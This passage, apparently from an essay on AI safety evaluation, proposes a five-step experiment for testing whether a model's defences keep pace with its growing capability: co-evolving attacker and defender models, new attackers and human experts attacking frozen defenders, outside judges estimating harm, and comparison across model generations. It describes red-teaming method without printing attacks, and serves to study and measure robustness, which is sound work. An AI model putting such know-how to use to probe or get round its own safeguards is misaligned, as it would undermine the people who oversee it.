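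### A direct test of scaling

To test the scaling claim itself, a developer would have to make the model more capable between rounds and see what happens to its defences. One such experiment could run as follows:

1. Start with a defender that has passed a gate like ReSI's, and train it in a new skill, such as using a new kind of tool. Before any further safety training, measure how many of the old repairs have survived.
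2. Let the attacker and defender co-evolve with a fixed budget. Train a second copy of the defender on a fixed set of attacks with the same budget, to see what co-evolution adds.
3. Freeze both defenders. Train new attackers against each of them with several different amounts of computation, and let human experts attack them as well.
4. Have people and a verifier from outside the loop judge the results, and estimate how much harm each successful attack could do.
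5. Repeat all this over several generations of models.

The third step would show how the effort needed for a successful attack changes from one generation to the next. If attackers need ten times as much computation to reach the same success rate against each new model, while the computation available to them grows only threefold between releases, the defence is improving relative to the attackers. To check whether the risk also stays below a fixed limit, the developer would have to combine the success rates with the number of attacks and the harm estimates from the fourth step, because a new skill can increase the harm from each failure faster than the defences reduce the number of failures.
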